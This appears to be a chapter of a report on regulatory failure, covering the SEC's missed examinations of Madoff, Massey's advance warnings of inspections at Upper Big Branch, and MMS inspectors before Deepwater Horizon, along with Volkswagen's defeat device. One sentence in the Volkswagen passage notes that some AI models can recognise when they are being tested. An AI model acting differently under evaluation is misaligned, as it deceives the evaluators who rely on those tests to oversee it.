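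His other argument needed only published figures. An option is a contract between two parties, and the exchange reports how many contracts are outstanding, a figure called open interest. Each S&P 100 contract covered $100 times the value of the index, which closed at 776.75 on May 2, 2000. On that day the options exchange in Chicago reported 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts:

102,745 × $100 × 776.75 = about $8.0 billion of calls

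122,731 × $100 × 776.75 = about $9.5 billion of puts

According to the strategy's marketing material, the calls sold and the puts bought would each equal the value of the shares. In his main argument, Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed between $3 billion and $7 billion this way. At $3 billion, Madoff would have needed 38 per cent of all existing calls and 31 per cent of all existing puts. At $7 billion, he would have needed 88 per cent of the calls and 73 per cent of the puts. Markopolos thought that other traders would have noticed such a large position and traded against it. In his covering e-mail, he passed on an estimate of more than $12 billion, which would have required more options than existed.

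The claim that too few options existed depended on how much money Madoff managed, which outsiders could only guess. Madoff could also have answered that he bought options privately from banks, where they would not appear in the exchange's figures. Employees of another investment firm, checking their firm's stake in Madoff, considered that possibility in e-mails that the SEC came across in 2004. They thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of so many private trades. Varma, a finance professor who read the 2005 submission after the fraud collapsed, judged its argument about returns "absolutely correct" and its argument about open interest valid.

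In 2001 Markopolos wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions", and he acknowledged that Madoff might be earning real profits by some undisclosed means. He asked for an SEC visit. The Boston office sent his submission to New York, where the staff turned it down after one day, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. Two trade journals, MAR/Hedge and Barron's, published sceptical articles about Madoff's returns that spring. The director of the SEC's examination office apparently believed that the Barron's article alone justified an examination, but the office did not open one for more than two years.

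### Two examinations at once, 2003–2005

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager whom the SEC considered highly credible told its examination office in Washington that nobody could match Madoff's strategy and that the options market seemed too small for it. The office did nothing for about six months, until a separate tip suggested that Madoff was front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's large order to profit when that order moves the price.

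The team then focused the examination on front-running because that was what it knew how to investigate. Colleagues who specialised in investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and ask who held the assets, but they never saw the plan. A broker can only front-run with real trades, so by investigating front-running the examiners assumed that Madoff was trading.

The consultants Kotz hired re-examined this work in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). Some members of the Washington team had never seen the hedge fund manager's complaint. Their branch chief was promoted early on and nobody replaced him. The team noticed that Madoff's trades did not settle on the industry's normal three-day schedule and that some option trades came before the share purchases they were meant to protect,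 but it could explain neither. Supervisors then moved the examiners to an urgent review of mutual funds, and the examiners never went back to Madoff or wrote a closing report.

Meanwhile, the SEC's New York office was preparing an examination prompted by the e-mails it had found in 2004. It waited eight months for an examiner who was supposed to understand options. In 2005 it sent Peter Lamore and William Ostrow. Madoff later described them to Kotz as "two young fellows", according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*. The two examiners also looked for front-running and for cherry-picking, or giving the profitable trades to favoured accounts. They had no written plan and, for much of their time on site, no supervisor.

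Neither office knew about the other's examination. Washington had not entered its examination in the agency's tracking system, and the New York team learned of it in May 2005 from Madoff, who said he had already handed over the information they wanted.

### How Madoff handled his visitors

Madoff was the New York examiners' main contact and controlled whom they spoke to at the firm. One examiner remembered him as "charismatic", but he grew agitated and angry when examiners asked for certain documents. He also tried to impress them by dropping the names of senior SEC officials, as Lincoln Daily News (2009) reported from Kotz's findings. An examiner who deals with only one person cannot check his account against anyone else's, and risks angering him with every awkward question.

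Madoff kept changing his story. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15." He said that he had stopped using options in January 2004. This answered the question about option volume, but it contradicted both the magazine articles and the e-mails that had prompted the examination. One examiner did not believe the account numbers Madoff gave him. Both teams found that the little-known advisory business earned much more than the famous market-making business, and neither thought this suspicious.

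The staff asked Madoff himself to explain each contradiction. On June 2, 2005, a New York examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running and noted that his timing was "excellent (buy low & sell high)." The examiner suspected, without having analysed it, that Madoff had superior information about orders from Europe. The office closed the examination even though, as the supervisor later admitted, the team had never found out where the returns came from and could not rule out some other illegality.

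The documents were as unreliable as the answers. In 2014 a federal jury in New York convicted five of Madoff's former employees, including two computer programmers who had written software that produced false trading records to show to regulators and auditors. Spending more time on those records would probably not have helped the examiners much. A senior SEC examiner told Kotz that people who steal money are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2009).

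### The investigation of 2005–2007

Markopolos's third submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely." On November 3, 2005, the SEC's Boston office referred him to its New York office, where enforcement lawyers, who can take testimony and bring charges, agreed the same day to look into his claims.

They asked colleagues who had just examined the firm. One manager replied in an e-mail among the SEC's exhibits (2005) that these were "basically some of the same issues we investigated". Lamore was more dismissive, describing Markopolos in another of the SEC exhibits (2005) as being on "a fishing expedition", out to make money and without "the detailed understanding of Madoffs operations that we do". Markopolos had asked in 2001 for any reward that was due, but in a passage of his 2005 submission that Skinner (2008)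 reprints, he acknowledged that the SEC paid nothing for exposing a Ponzi scheme.

Lamore's e-mail shows how a visit can do harm. The examiners left Madoff's offices without an explanation for his returns, yet they believed they understood his business better than an outsider could. What they knew of it had come largely from Madoff, and their confidence helped to discredit the one person who was right.

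The enforcement staff were inexperienced as well. One of them testified to Kotz's office that she had "never" worked on a Ponzi scheme and had done few investigations of any kind, according to a transcript the SEC released. The staff turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the feeder funds had told their investors enough. Madoff contradicted himself again when he testified in May 2006, and they accepted his explanations as plausible. When asked how he beat the market so consistently, he answered "Some people feel the market", according to the report as quoted in The American Prospect.

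In 2006 the SEC made Madoff register as an investment adviser, which brought him within reach of its adviser examiners, but they did not examine him. On November 20, 2007 the New York office wrote to his lawyers that it had finished its investigation and would recommend no action. In March 2008 the chairman's office received a letter claiming that Madoff kept two sets of records, one on a computer he always carried. The fraud lasted another nine months and ended only when he confessed.

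### The check that nobody completed

Madoff's brokerage acted as custodian of his clients' assets, so any American shares he bought for them should have appeared in its account at the depository. Kotz's consultants checked this themselves for 14 large companies whose shares Madoff claimed to hold for one feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, on January 26, 2005. Madoff's paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares, almost 400 times the 90,200 that the depository's records showed for his whole firm. Most of those 90,200 probably belonged to the market-making business.

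The consultants also compared trading volumes for another feeder fund manager, Kingate, using selected stocks over four trading days in March 2005. For every stock on every day, the trades on Kingate's statements were 2 to 12 times the total that Madoff's firm had reported to the market. On March 14, he claimed to have traded 1,643,600 Oracle shares for Kingate, but his firm had reported about 136,850.

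A comparison of this kind could be inconclusive. Madoff claimed that on some days he had moved all of Fairfield's money into US Treasury bills, which he could have held at foreign institutions outside the SEC's reach. He also claimed to trade American shares in Europe before New York opened, though so few people traded then that the claim was itself suspicious. The consultants therefore wrote that the comparison would "likely" have uncovered the fraud after further inquiry. Kotz was more confident and told the Senate that it would have exposed the scheme. Private investors could not have made the comparison, because only the SEC, the markets' own regulators and the clearing organisations could see the records.

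SEC staff came close to an outside check at least seven times:

| Date | Outside source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The depository | Asked Madoff for the depository's records |
| December 2003 | NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data and did not send it, because the data would take too long to review |
| May 2005 | Barclays, the bank that Madoff said cleared his trades | Read a reply that his account showed no recent activity, and did not pursue it |
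| June 2005 | The feeder funds | Proposed to visit them, but a supervisor refused |
| 2005–2007 | NASD | Learned that Madoff held no options on the date in question, and went no further |
| 2005–2007 | The European firms Madoff said he traded with | Drafted a letter and did not send it |
| May 2006 | The depository | Took Madoff's account number and did not call |

The Barclays reply went to an assistant director, and his examiners testified that they never saw it. The reply also mentioned a relationship between Madoff and a British affiliate of the bank, but nobody contacted the affiliate. In June 2005 the supervisor seems to have feared that the funds would withdraw their money from Madoff and that someone would then sue SEC staff.

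Madoff understood better than the SEC's lawyers that checking his account with DTC would expose him. The Royal Gazette's *Madoff was 'astonished' to escape detection by SEC* quotes him telling Kotz that after he gave the lawyers his account number on a Friday in 2006, he thought, "Monday morning they'll call DTC and this will be over". Kotz considered their failure to check with DTC perhaps the worst of the investigation.

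### Inexperience or deference

Kotz looked for corruption but found no evidence that anyone who worked on an examination or investigation had a financial or other improper connection with the Madoffs that affected the work, or that senior officials had interfered. One SEC official, Eric Swanson, had a romantic relationship with Madoff's niece Shana and later married her. Kotz examined the relationship at length and did not find that it had influenced the examinations.

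The rest of the record supports him. Teams without the right skills looked for the wrong offence, failed to share information and moved on when something more urgent came up. Staff left a letter unsent because the data would take too long to read, which is better evidence of fatigue than of corruption. The examiners visited for two months, hardly long enough to form the loyalties that rotation rules are meant to prevent. Madoff also plainly intended to deceive, and he used crude evasion on inexperienced people who trusted him.

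But Kotz's finding covers only whether anyone had a connection or received an instruction that changed the result. Kwak's account of cultural capture requires neither, since regulators may defer to people they regard as more prestigious, and there is evidence of that here. *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, the law firm Cooley's summary of OIG-509, cites a conference call in which a senior examiner in Washington reminded a junior one that Madoff "was a very well-connected, powerful, person." The enforcement staff doubted the complaints partly because he did not fit the "profile" of a Ponzi operator. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees and deliberately dropped officials' names, so if this was capture, he had tried to bring it about.

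In 1992 the SEC moved quickly against Avellino & Bienes, who were obscure, but left Madoff alone, though he was eminent and held all the money. The two cases are only roughly comparable, because Avellino & Bienes had committed a registration violation that was easy to prove, while Madoff had not obviously broken any rule.

The supervisor's fear of lawsuits also fits the cultural account, as does the Washington team's failure to approach Madoff's clients, which the consultants thought might reflect worry about disrupting his business. In both cases the staff may have protected the firm from the consequences of being checked. Still, deference seems to have made the staff less suspicious without determining their decisions. They skipped outside checks in both Washington and New York, whether or not they were busy, under different managers and for different stated reasons, and the agency had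 no rule requiring such checks. Several private investors dealt with the same charming, well-connected man and had no power to demand anything from him, yet the same warning signs led them to keep their money away. They had money at stake, while the SEC's staff lost nothing by believing him, at least at the time. The agency promoted one of the two main examiners on one team for his work on Madoff, and gave the enforcement lawyer its highest performance rating, in part for her understanding of the case.

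Madoff also used the failed examinations to reassure hesitant clients. He told them that the SEC had examined him and found nothing, and Kotz concluded that this persuaded some of them to invest in the fraud.

### Reforms and the custody rule

Kotz's consultants made 37 recommendations, and the examination office accepted all of them. The consultants said examiners should verify a sample of trades or balances with an outside party whenever a complaint makes specific allegations of fraud, and should have direct access to the databases of the depository and the markets' own regulators. Managers should tell the office's director why staff had not assessed a tip within 30 days, and should state plainly that they would support examiners who contacted a firm's clients. Half the examination staff should hold a professional qualification, such as certified fraud examiner, within three years. The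 SEC had already begun training more than 300 examiners for that certificate, and in August 2009 it announced a new office to sort the hundreds of thousands of tips it received each year.

The recommendation on outside checks applies only after someone has alleged fraud. The SEC partly closed this gap in December 2009, when it tightened its custody rule, which governs investment advisers who hold their clients' money or securities or can get at them. Some of these advisers must now undergo an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant, who confirms that the assets exist, so verification at those firms no longer depends on an SEC examiner being suspicious. The accountant must report any serious discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. The SEC exempted advisers that have custody only because they deduct their fees from clients' accounts, and it treats advisers to pooled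 funds as complying if the funds undergo an annual audit. An adviser that acts as its own custodian or uses an affiliate, as Madoff did, must use an accountant whom the national audit oversight board inspects, and must also obtain a report on the custodian's controls.

It depends on the accountant, however, whom the adviser chooses and pays. Madoff had an auditor throughout. Complaints to the SEC in 2003 and 2004 questioned that auditor's independence, but neither examination team looked into it. The auditor pleaded guilty in 2009, after years of certifying the firm's accounts without properly auditing them. The requirement to use an inspected accountant is meant to exclude such auditors.

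Advisers have struggled to follow the rule. In March 2013 the SEC's examiners warned that they had found custody problems in more than 140 recent examinations, about a third of those with significant deficiencies. Some advisers had not realised that they had custody, and some had arranged "surprise" examinations that took place at the same time every year.

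## Upper Big Branch: a mine that warned its miners of inspectors, 2010

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, an underground coal mine in southern West Virginia run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. It was the deadliest American coal mining disaster in nearly 40 years. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had constantly sent inspectors to the mine, and one of them was underground that day, about four miles from where the explosion began.

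Madoff deceived his examiners with false papers and changing stories. Massey also kept misleading records, and it altered the mine itself shortly before an inspector reached each part. Massey's evasion is better documented than that in any of the other cases, and several people went to prison in connection with it. But inspectors also walked past hazards that nobody had hidden, so evasion explains only part of the failure.

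### The explosion

Coal gives off methane, so a mine needs a steady flow of air to carry the gas away. Miners also have to clear away coal dust and cover what remains with rock dust, usually powdered limestone, to keep it from burning. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, the December 2011 report by MSHA investigators Page, Watkins and colleagues, concluded that Massey had neglected all of these precautions.

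The explosion probably started at the longwall shearer, a machine that cuts coal with rotating drums as it moves along a wall of coal. Its worn bits struck sandstone and left streaks of hot metal, and seven of the water sprays that should have helped to cool the metal were missing. The heat lit methane that had collected because a roof fall was blocking the airflow. Investigators estimated that only about 300 cubic feet of methane exploded, but the blast lifted coal dust into the air and ignited it, and flame spread through some 31 million cubic feet of tunnels. The explosion killed men about 5,000 feet away. Of the 1,353 dust samples investigators took from the affected area, 90.5 per cent contained too little rock dust.

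Massey blamed a sudden flood of gas, which would have made the dust and the inspections matter much less. The investigators rejected this. If methane alone had fuelled an explosion of that extent, the pressures would have been far higher than those they calculated from the damage. A detector that two company officials carried into the mine two hours after the explosion also recorded no more than 0.3 per cent methane.

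### How the warning travelled

The 1977 Mine Act, which MSHA enforces, forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection. A security guard at Upper Big Branch testified that he had orders to alert the mine whenever MSHA inspectors came onto the property. A dispatcher then passed the warning to foremen and miners by radio or mine phone. One dispatcher described this as part of the job, and several said that upper management had told them to do it and that there would be consequences if they failed.

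The crews had only a short time to prepare, and a foreman described the work as sometimes "chaos." Miners tightened the curtains that steer air towards the coal face and spread rock dust. Managers sent men to adjust the ventilation controls so that more air reached the section the inspector was heading for, which left less air for miners working elsewhere. The inspector missed the usual conditions, and the inspection could make other parts of the mine more dangerous while it lasted. If a crew could not fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped work, and the inspector never saw the section producing coal.

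The warnings did not always work. One of Massey's own production reports for March 2, 2010 recorded that an inspector had shut down a section for lack of air. On the evening shift that day, the crew in the same section had to stop and clear methane that had reached 1.5 per cent.

### The second set of books

Mine operators must check for hazards before and during every shift, and in some areas weekly, and must record what they find in a book that inspectors and miners can read. At Upper Big Branch, foremen also wrote production and maintenance reports for managers. Page and colleagues found hazards in these internal reports that were missing from the official book, including:

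- January 7, 2010: air flowed the wrong way on a working section, which cost 230 minutes of production.
- March 1: someone had removed eight water sprays from the shearer, and the crew ran it like that for the rest of the shift.
- March 2: the methane at 1.5 per cent.
- March 16: low air and a bad roof on the same section.

The entry about the sprays is the most damaging, since missing sprays helped cause the ignition five weeks later. According to Safety and Health Magazine, Kevin Stricklin, who ran MSHA's coal division, said a second book is not illegal in itself, but an operator must record hazards in the official one. Several witnesses said managers had pressed them not to record hazards there. A victim's relative who had worked at the mine told the Associated Press (2011), "You put in an inspection report what you wanted the inspectors to see."

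Some hazards may have been missing from the official book because nobody had looked for them. One examiner had not switched on his gas detector since March 18, more than two weeks before the explosion, and several examiners testified that the company had never trained them for the work. An inspector reading an empty entry could not tell whether it reflected concealment, laziness or ignorance.

Massey also reported fewer injuries than it had. For 2009 it reported 5.81 injuries that caused missed workdays per 200,000 hours worked. MSHA audited the records after the explosion and raised the figure to 10.24, compared with a national average of 4.04.

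The miners knew all this and could have told MSHA, which ran a free telephone line for complaints, but nobody at the mine had complained since June 2006. Miners testified that they expected to lose their jobs if they complained. After a crew stopped work to repair its ventilation, a foreman heard the mine superintendent pass on a threat from the subsidiary's president to "get rid of every one of you". This silence matters as much as the warnings or the books, because miners were the one source of information that did not depend on an inspector being in the right place.

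Most of this evidence is testimony, and MSHA had an interest in blaming Massey. The company's side is largely missing because 19 people from Massey and its subsidiary refused to testify, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. But guards, dispatchers, foremen and miners described the same chain of calls from different positions, and Massey's own reports show what the official book left out.

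### The prosecutions

The Mine Act punishes giving advance notice of an inspection with at most six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, and prosecutors used other charges. Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's head of security, told investigators that company policy forbade guards to warn anyone of an inspection, though he had told the guards to give warnings. In October 2011 a federal jury convicted him of lying to investigators and of obstructing justice by ordering a miner to dispose of documents they wanted. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

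Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to obstruct MSHA and admitted taking part in the warnings. He was sentenced to 21 months in prison. David Hughart, who had run other Massey mines, pleaded guilty in 2013 to a similar conspiracy and was sentenced to 42 months. Hughart had not worked at Upper Big Branch, so his plea is evidence that other Massey mines also gave warnings. He told the court that the warnings were the chief executive's policy.

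In 2015 a jury convicted the chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and he received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The courts established that the warnings happened and that managers took part, but the jury did not convict Blankenship of the felony of conspiring to defraud the government by obstructing its inspectors.

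MSHA also issued Massey 12 citations and orders for violations that contributed to the explosion. It classed nine of them as flagrant, its most serious category, including one for the advance warnings. It issued another 357 citations and orders for violations that did not directly contribute.

### What the inspectors could have seen

MSHA inspectors were visitors rather than residents, but they came so often that the difference is smaller than it sounds. The law requires at least four complete inspections of every underground mine each year, plus unscheduled spot inspections at mines that release a lot of methane. In a review of its own conduct, MSHA (2012) counted 2,682 hours at Upper Big Branch in the 18 months before the explosion. That is about 34 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. But MSHA divided the work among a changing group, and 31 inspectors and specialists issued citations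 there.

During the regular inspection in the first quarter of 2010, MSHA staff spent 91 hours in the working sections, 175 elsewhere underground and 154 on the surface, where they spent some of the time on paperwork.

MSHA's inspectors showed no obvious leniency. In the 18 months before the explosion, they cited 684 violations, for which MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. In 2009 they issued 50 citations and orders for "unwarrantable failure", a more serious class of negligence, compared with 29 in the previous nine years. In the last six months, they found such violations at more than nine times the average rate per inspection hour at other longwall mines. These figures are hard to reconcile with capture. The internal reviewers also looked for conflicts of interest and concluded that none had affected MSHA's work at the mine.

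Yet the inspectors missed hazards that were in plain view. The mine's plan required two rows of extra roof supports in the passage where the explosion began, but Massey had installed only one. MSHA inspected that passage four times after approving the plan in December 2009 but never cited the missing row. Inspectors also failed to cite heavy accumulations of coal dust. Some followed an outdated procedure for sampling dust, so they took no samples in several newly mined areas. MSHA told them to judge the rock dust in older areas by eye, although studies had shown this was unreliable.

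Massey's official books had gaps but still contained plenty of evidence of hazards. In one book, examiners recorded on all 90 producing shifts in the month before the explosion that the same conveyor belt needed cleaning. Another book listed more than 75 hazards in the airways between January and March 2010 but only six corrections. Inspectors could read both books, but the internal reviewers concluded that inspectors had not used such records effectively.

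Inexperience explains much of this. Budget cuts had thinned MSHA's workforce before 2006, and all but one of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had joined since the mine disasters of that year. The least experienced had been with the agency for 13 months, and new recruits need about two years to qualify fully. The reviewers counted more than 4,500 pages of written instructions for the agency's coal enforcement staff. MSHA had also lost track of a known hazard at the mine. Its engineers had investigated an inrush of methane there in 2004 and suggested ways to limit another. By 2009 the managers who knew about it had left, the reports were not in the files that staff consulted, and the people who reviewed the new ventilation plan did not know about the problem.

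Other findings never led to action. On July 8, 2009, an inspector measured up to 2.35 per cent methane on a section where Massey's examiner had recorded none. The next day, another inspector found 2.9 per cent methane and coal up to two feet deep in the same section. He judged this highly likely to cause a permanently disabling injury. His supervisor and an assistant district manager backed a special investigation, which could have led to penalties against individual managers. The district's chief special investigator refused because the coal had lain there for only about eight hours and "did not pose a high degree of risk."

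That was one of six cases in which the inspector and two levels of management recommended an investigation. MSHA carried out a preliminary inquiry into only one of them. The internal reviewers blamed a shortage of staff. MSHA also failed to refer eight violations to headquarters as possibly flagrant, and a computer error kept the mine off a list of possible repeat offenders that could face tougher measures.

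The Labor Department asked outside experts to assess the internal review. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the Independent Assessment Panel accepted that Massey had caused the explosion and had hidden violations, but wrote that Massey "did not, and could not, conceal" the float dust or the missing roof supports. The panel thought that inspectors could not have prevented the first spark, but that a citation for the supports would have made the roof fall less likely, and that firm action on the dust would have led Massey to treat it or MSHA to stop the mine. It concluded that timely enforcement would have made the disaster less likely and might have prevented it.

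This argument is stronger for some kinds of enforcement than for others. MSHA had already cited the mine 49 times since the start of 2009 under its rules on combustible material and rock dust, and the dust was still there in April 2010. More citations of the same kind might have changed little. Stopping production or pursuing managers personally would have been harder to ignore, and those were the powers MSHA used least. In *Upper Big Branch*, the report of an independent panel appointed by West Virginia's governor, McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011) similarly found that MSHA had not used all the tools it had. They also faulted the state's mine inspectors.

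A regulator has a reason to stress evasion, because being deceived is less embarrassing than missing something obvious. When the independent assessment came out, MSHA head Joseph Main repeated the point about Massey's deception and did not address the failures the assessment described, according to WGBH's *Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012).

The Independent Assessment Panel also found that the internal reviewers had asked whether inspectors knew the rules but had not properly explored why an inspector who knew a rule might fail to apply it. The reviewers could therefore have missed cultural or psychological pressure on inspectors, though the record of citations suggests that such pressure was not the main problem.

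After the explosion, MSHA began sending teams of experienced inspectors to mines with poor records, partly to give operators less chance to hide violations. By the end of 2011 it had made 387 of these "impact inspections" and found almost 7,700 violations.

### How firms in other industries manage what inspectors see

Advance notice can be open and legal. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected foreign plants that make medicines for Americans, it usually gave them notice itself. GAO told Congress in December 2019 that this notice could be as long as 12 weeks, while the agency rarely warned plants in the United States. The FDA had practical reasons, such as visas and the cost of a wasted trip. But some of its investigators said that notice gave plants time to fix problems before an inspection, a weakness that came to light when GAO interviewed them.

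Inspectors abroad also depended on the plant to speak with its staff. GAO found that the FDA generally did not send translators, so an investigator might have to question workers through an employee of the firm or someone the firm had hired. Even if that interpreter is honest, the inspector may be unable to tell whether a worker has given a full answer.

Volkswagen built its evasion into the software of its diesel cars, which used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory emissions tests and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed it by paying engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen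 blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators held up approval of its next diesel models. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, which creates the same difficulty for their evaluators.

A firm can also choose which facts to pass on. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided what training 737 MAX pilots would need. The officials believed that MCAS, a flight-control system, operated only in rare high-speed conditions. The two pilots learned in 2016 that it could also operate at low speed but did not tell the officials, who therefore left MCAS out of their report on training. The officials learned this after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. It is less certain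 that one of the pilots meant to deceive them, because a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

Lawyers can slow an inquiry without hiding anything. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars whose ignition switches could slip and cut the engine, and the federal road safety agency sent it 107 questions, due by April 3. GM left more than a third of them without a full answer, explaining that a lawyer it had hired was still investigating. The agency replied that GM must already have had much of the information and fined it $7,000 a day. The deadline made the delay obvious, but the defect had been harder to find because GM had changed the switch years earlier without changing its part number. An engineer working for the family of a woman who died in one of the cars discovered the change by taking old and new switches apart and comparing them.

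## The Minerals Management Service: offshore inspectors before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Few federal rules covered the decisions that went wrong at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, so BP had less need to hide hazards than Massey, which hid its own because they broke the rules. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on it. Eleven workers died, and nearly five million barrels of oil spilled into the sea over the next three months.

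The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Interior Department, policed offshore safety. After the blowout, official investigators found that MMS had no rules for several of the critical steps and that its staff did not know enough to question BP's plans. They found no evidence that gifts or favours had played any part, although MMS already had a reputation for corruption and many people blamed the blowout on capture.

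### An agency that earned money from what it policed

The Interior Department set up MMS in 1982. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and inspected their platforms and rigs. Strict safety enforcement could therefore slow the drilling that brought in the money. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the blowout as saying that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the government created the conflict when it designed the agency, and no company had to do anything.

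MMS inspectors visited platforms by helicopter, worked through a checklist and flew back. In April 2010, about 60 inspectors covered roughly 4,000 platforms in the Gulf, or one for every 67. The work had also become harder. The number of Gulf wells producing in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and deep reservoirs are often under very high pressure.

Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, according to the commission's finding, which Weaver cites in a law review article. The commission thought the difference in regulation was the most likely explanation. But the death rate includes everyday accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about blowouts.

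### Gifts and friendships

The Interior Department's Inspector General reported on MMS twice before the agency ceased to exist. The 2008 investigations found that more than a dozen current and former employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, used drugs and had sex with employees of energy companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). One former employee pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute two others, according to beSpacific's *Interior OIG Investigations of Minerals Management Service Employees*. These people worked mainly on the royalty side of the agency, so their conduct is weak evidence about safety inspection.

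The second investigation did concern inspectors, at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. It began with an anonymous letter about the office, and the acting Inspector General, Mary Kendall, released the results a month after the blowout. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes an office where accepting gifts was normal. Oil companies paid for inspectors' lunches and their entry in skeet-shooting and golf tournaments. Two inspectors flew on a private plane to the 2005 Peach Bowl, a college football game in Atlanta, with a manager from an offshore production company. The tickets cost $70 each, and federal employees could not accept gifts worth more than $20. One of the inspectors first told investigators he had paid the manager back for the tickets, but later said he had not.

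All MMS employees in the Gulf region had ethics training every year. Between 2005 and 2009, only one of them reported a gift or paid travel on the required form.

Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, accepted hunting and fishing trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. Afterwards, apparently at Rowan's request, he improperly issued a letter ordering the company to salvage a rig that had sunk in a hurricane. Rowan seemed to need the letter to help it collect $90 million in insurance. MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to failing to report the gifts. His case is the only one in the two Gulf investigations where an official favour clearly followed a gift.

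Several inspectors said they had stopped accepting invitations around the time of his dismissal, and the Inspector General concluded that the practice had declined drastically. The inspectors were under investigation and had good reason to say so, but it seems plausible that one dismissal could end the habit of accepting free lunches.

The friendships between inspectors and industry staff would be harder to end. The Lake Charles district manager told investigators that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies, often on the same platforms they now inspected, and had hunted and fished with industry staff since childhood. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," he said. In 2006 an inspector e-mailed an oil company employee that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." He told investigators he might have meant a skeet shoot, and denied ever neglecting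 his duties in return for a gift. His e-mail is the best evidence that personal ties weakened enforcement, and suggests the friendship mattered more to him than the gift.

The MMS case resembles Kwak's cultural capture, except that the inspectors already had the industry's outlook when MMS hired them, rather than absorbing it on the job. According to the Ecological Society of America, Elizabeth Birnbaum, who ran MMS until May 2010, also traced the problem to regulators living in the same communities as the people they regulated, and proposed rotating inspectors regularly. Moving inspectors between neighbouring districts on the Louisiana coast would probably not have separated them from many friends. Recruiting from elsewhere would have, but MMS relied on people with industry experience because they knew how a platform worked.

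### The job offer and the inspection forms

Investigators also found that an inspector had negotiated a job with a company while inspecting its platforms. In June 2008 an employee of Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners, told the inspector, who had worked there before, that the company would like to hire him. Within days he was discussing a $65,000 salary, and in August he left MMS for the company. In between, he inspected four of its platforms and cited no violations. The department's ethics guide required employees to get a written waiver before taking part in a matter affecting a prospective employer, and the Inspector General does not mention one.

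The dates and the negotiations, which investigators established, show a conflict of interest, but investigators did not establish that he was lenient with the company. In 47 earlier inspections of its platforms he had recorded 16 violations, about one for every three visits. If those violations came from 16 separate visits, a fair inspector would have had about a one in five chance of finding none on the next four, since (31/47)⁴ is roughly 0.19. If some visits produced several violations, four clean visits were even more likely.

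MMS gave annual "safe awards" to the companies with the fewest violations and penalties in each district, and the winners used them in their marketing. Island won two, in 2004 and 2006. An inspector who overlooked a violation could therefore help a friend win business as well as avoid a fine.

The most serious allegation remains unproven. A confidential source said that some inspectors let platform staff fill in the inspection forms in pencil and then wrote over the entries in ink. Investigators examined 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether any were fraudulent. The allegation was nearly impossible to test because, according to a lead inspector, inspectors often used pencil themselves and routinely signed each other's names.

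Kendall wrongly wrote in her covering memo that all the conduct in the report had occurred before 2007. The job talks took place in 2008, and one inspector admitted using crystal methamphetamine as late as February 2009. The Inspector General found the four inspections in the records of the New Orleans district, which also oversaw the Macondo well, so not all of the conduct occurred at a distant office. But the inspector who conducted them had left MMS 20 months before the blowout, and nothing links him to the well. Federal prosecutors had already declined the Lake Charles case in October 2009.

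### The test that no rule required

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by a team under the lawyer Fred Bartlit, gives the fullest account of how MMS handled the Macondo well. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon was about to leave the well, and BP planned to return later to produce oil from it. A drilling crew keeps oil and gas down by filling a well with a heavy fluid called mud. Before leaving, the crew seals the bottom with cement and replaces some of the mud with seawater, which is lighter. At Macondo, the cement pumped by the contractor Halliburton did not seal the well.

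A negative pressure test can reveal such a failure. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in. They ran the test on the day of the explosion, and Bartlit's team thought it clearly showed a leak. BP's supervisors on the rig concluded that the well was not leaking, partly because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced employees of Transocean, the rig's owner.

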